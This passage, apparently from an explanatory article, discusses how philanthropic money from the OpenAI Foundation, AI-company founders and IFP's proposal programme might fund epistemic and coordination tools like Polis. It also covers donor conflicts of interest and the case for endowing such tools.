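The $25 billion covers both causes, so a builder can't tell from it how much resilience work will receive. IFP reports the commitment as new funding for the field but doesn't say how much has been paid out. If half went to resilience over ten years, the foundation would spend $1.25 billion a year on it, more than 2,000 times Polis's budget. But resilience could also mean vaccines, power grids or computer security, which all have stronger lobbies than public deliberation.

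Gifts from AI companies' founders and staff could be just as important. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. If such donors gave $10 billion over ten years and 1% of it went to epistemic and coordination tools, the field would receive $10 million a year, enough to fund 18 organisations the size of Polis.

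A nonprofit can't pay salaries with pledged shares until someone sells them, and their value rises and falls with the AI industry. The donors also have an interest in what some tools find. A nonprofit that ranks chatbots by honesty would have trouble convincing the public if most of its income came from people who owned shares in one of the companies it ranked. A donor could give the money to an independent foundation and take no part in its decisions. It would be even better for some of the budget to come from people with no stake in AI.

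As money becomes easier to find, builders may become scarcer than funding. IFP reports that philanthropists and officials are asking it for more ideas about where to direct the new funds. It considers only projects that the market would not build soon enough or at all, and pays authors $10,000 for each plan it publishes. It expects a plan to take 8 to 14 weeks, and then introduces the author to donors and possible co-founders. The first collection, in 2025, had 16 proposals, one of which inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation.

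Large donors like to start projects, but someone also has to maintain the old ones. At a 4% annual payout, an endowment of about $14 million would cover Polis's 2024 budget indefinitely. That is less than a thousandth of the OpenAI Foundation's commitment. Endowing a tool would be a bargain if cities still needed it in 20 years, but a mistake if the next AI model could replace it. A donor might reasonably fund the tool for five years first and see whether cities keep using it.
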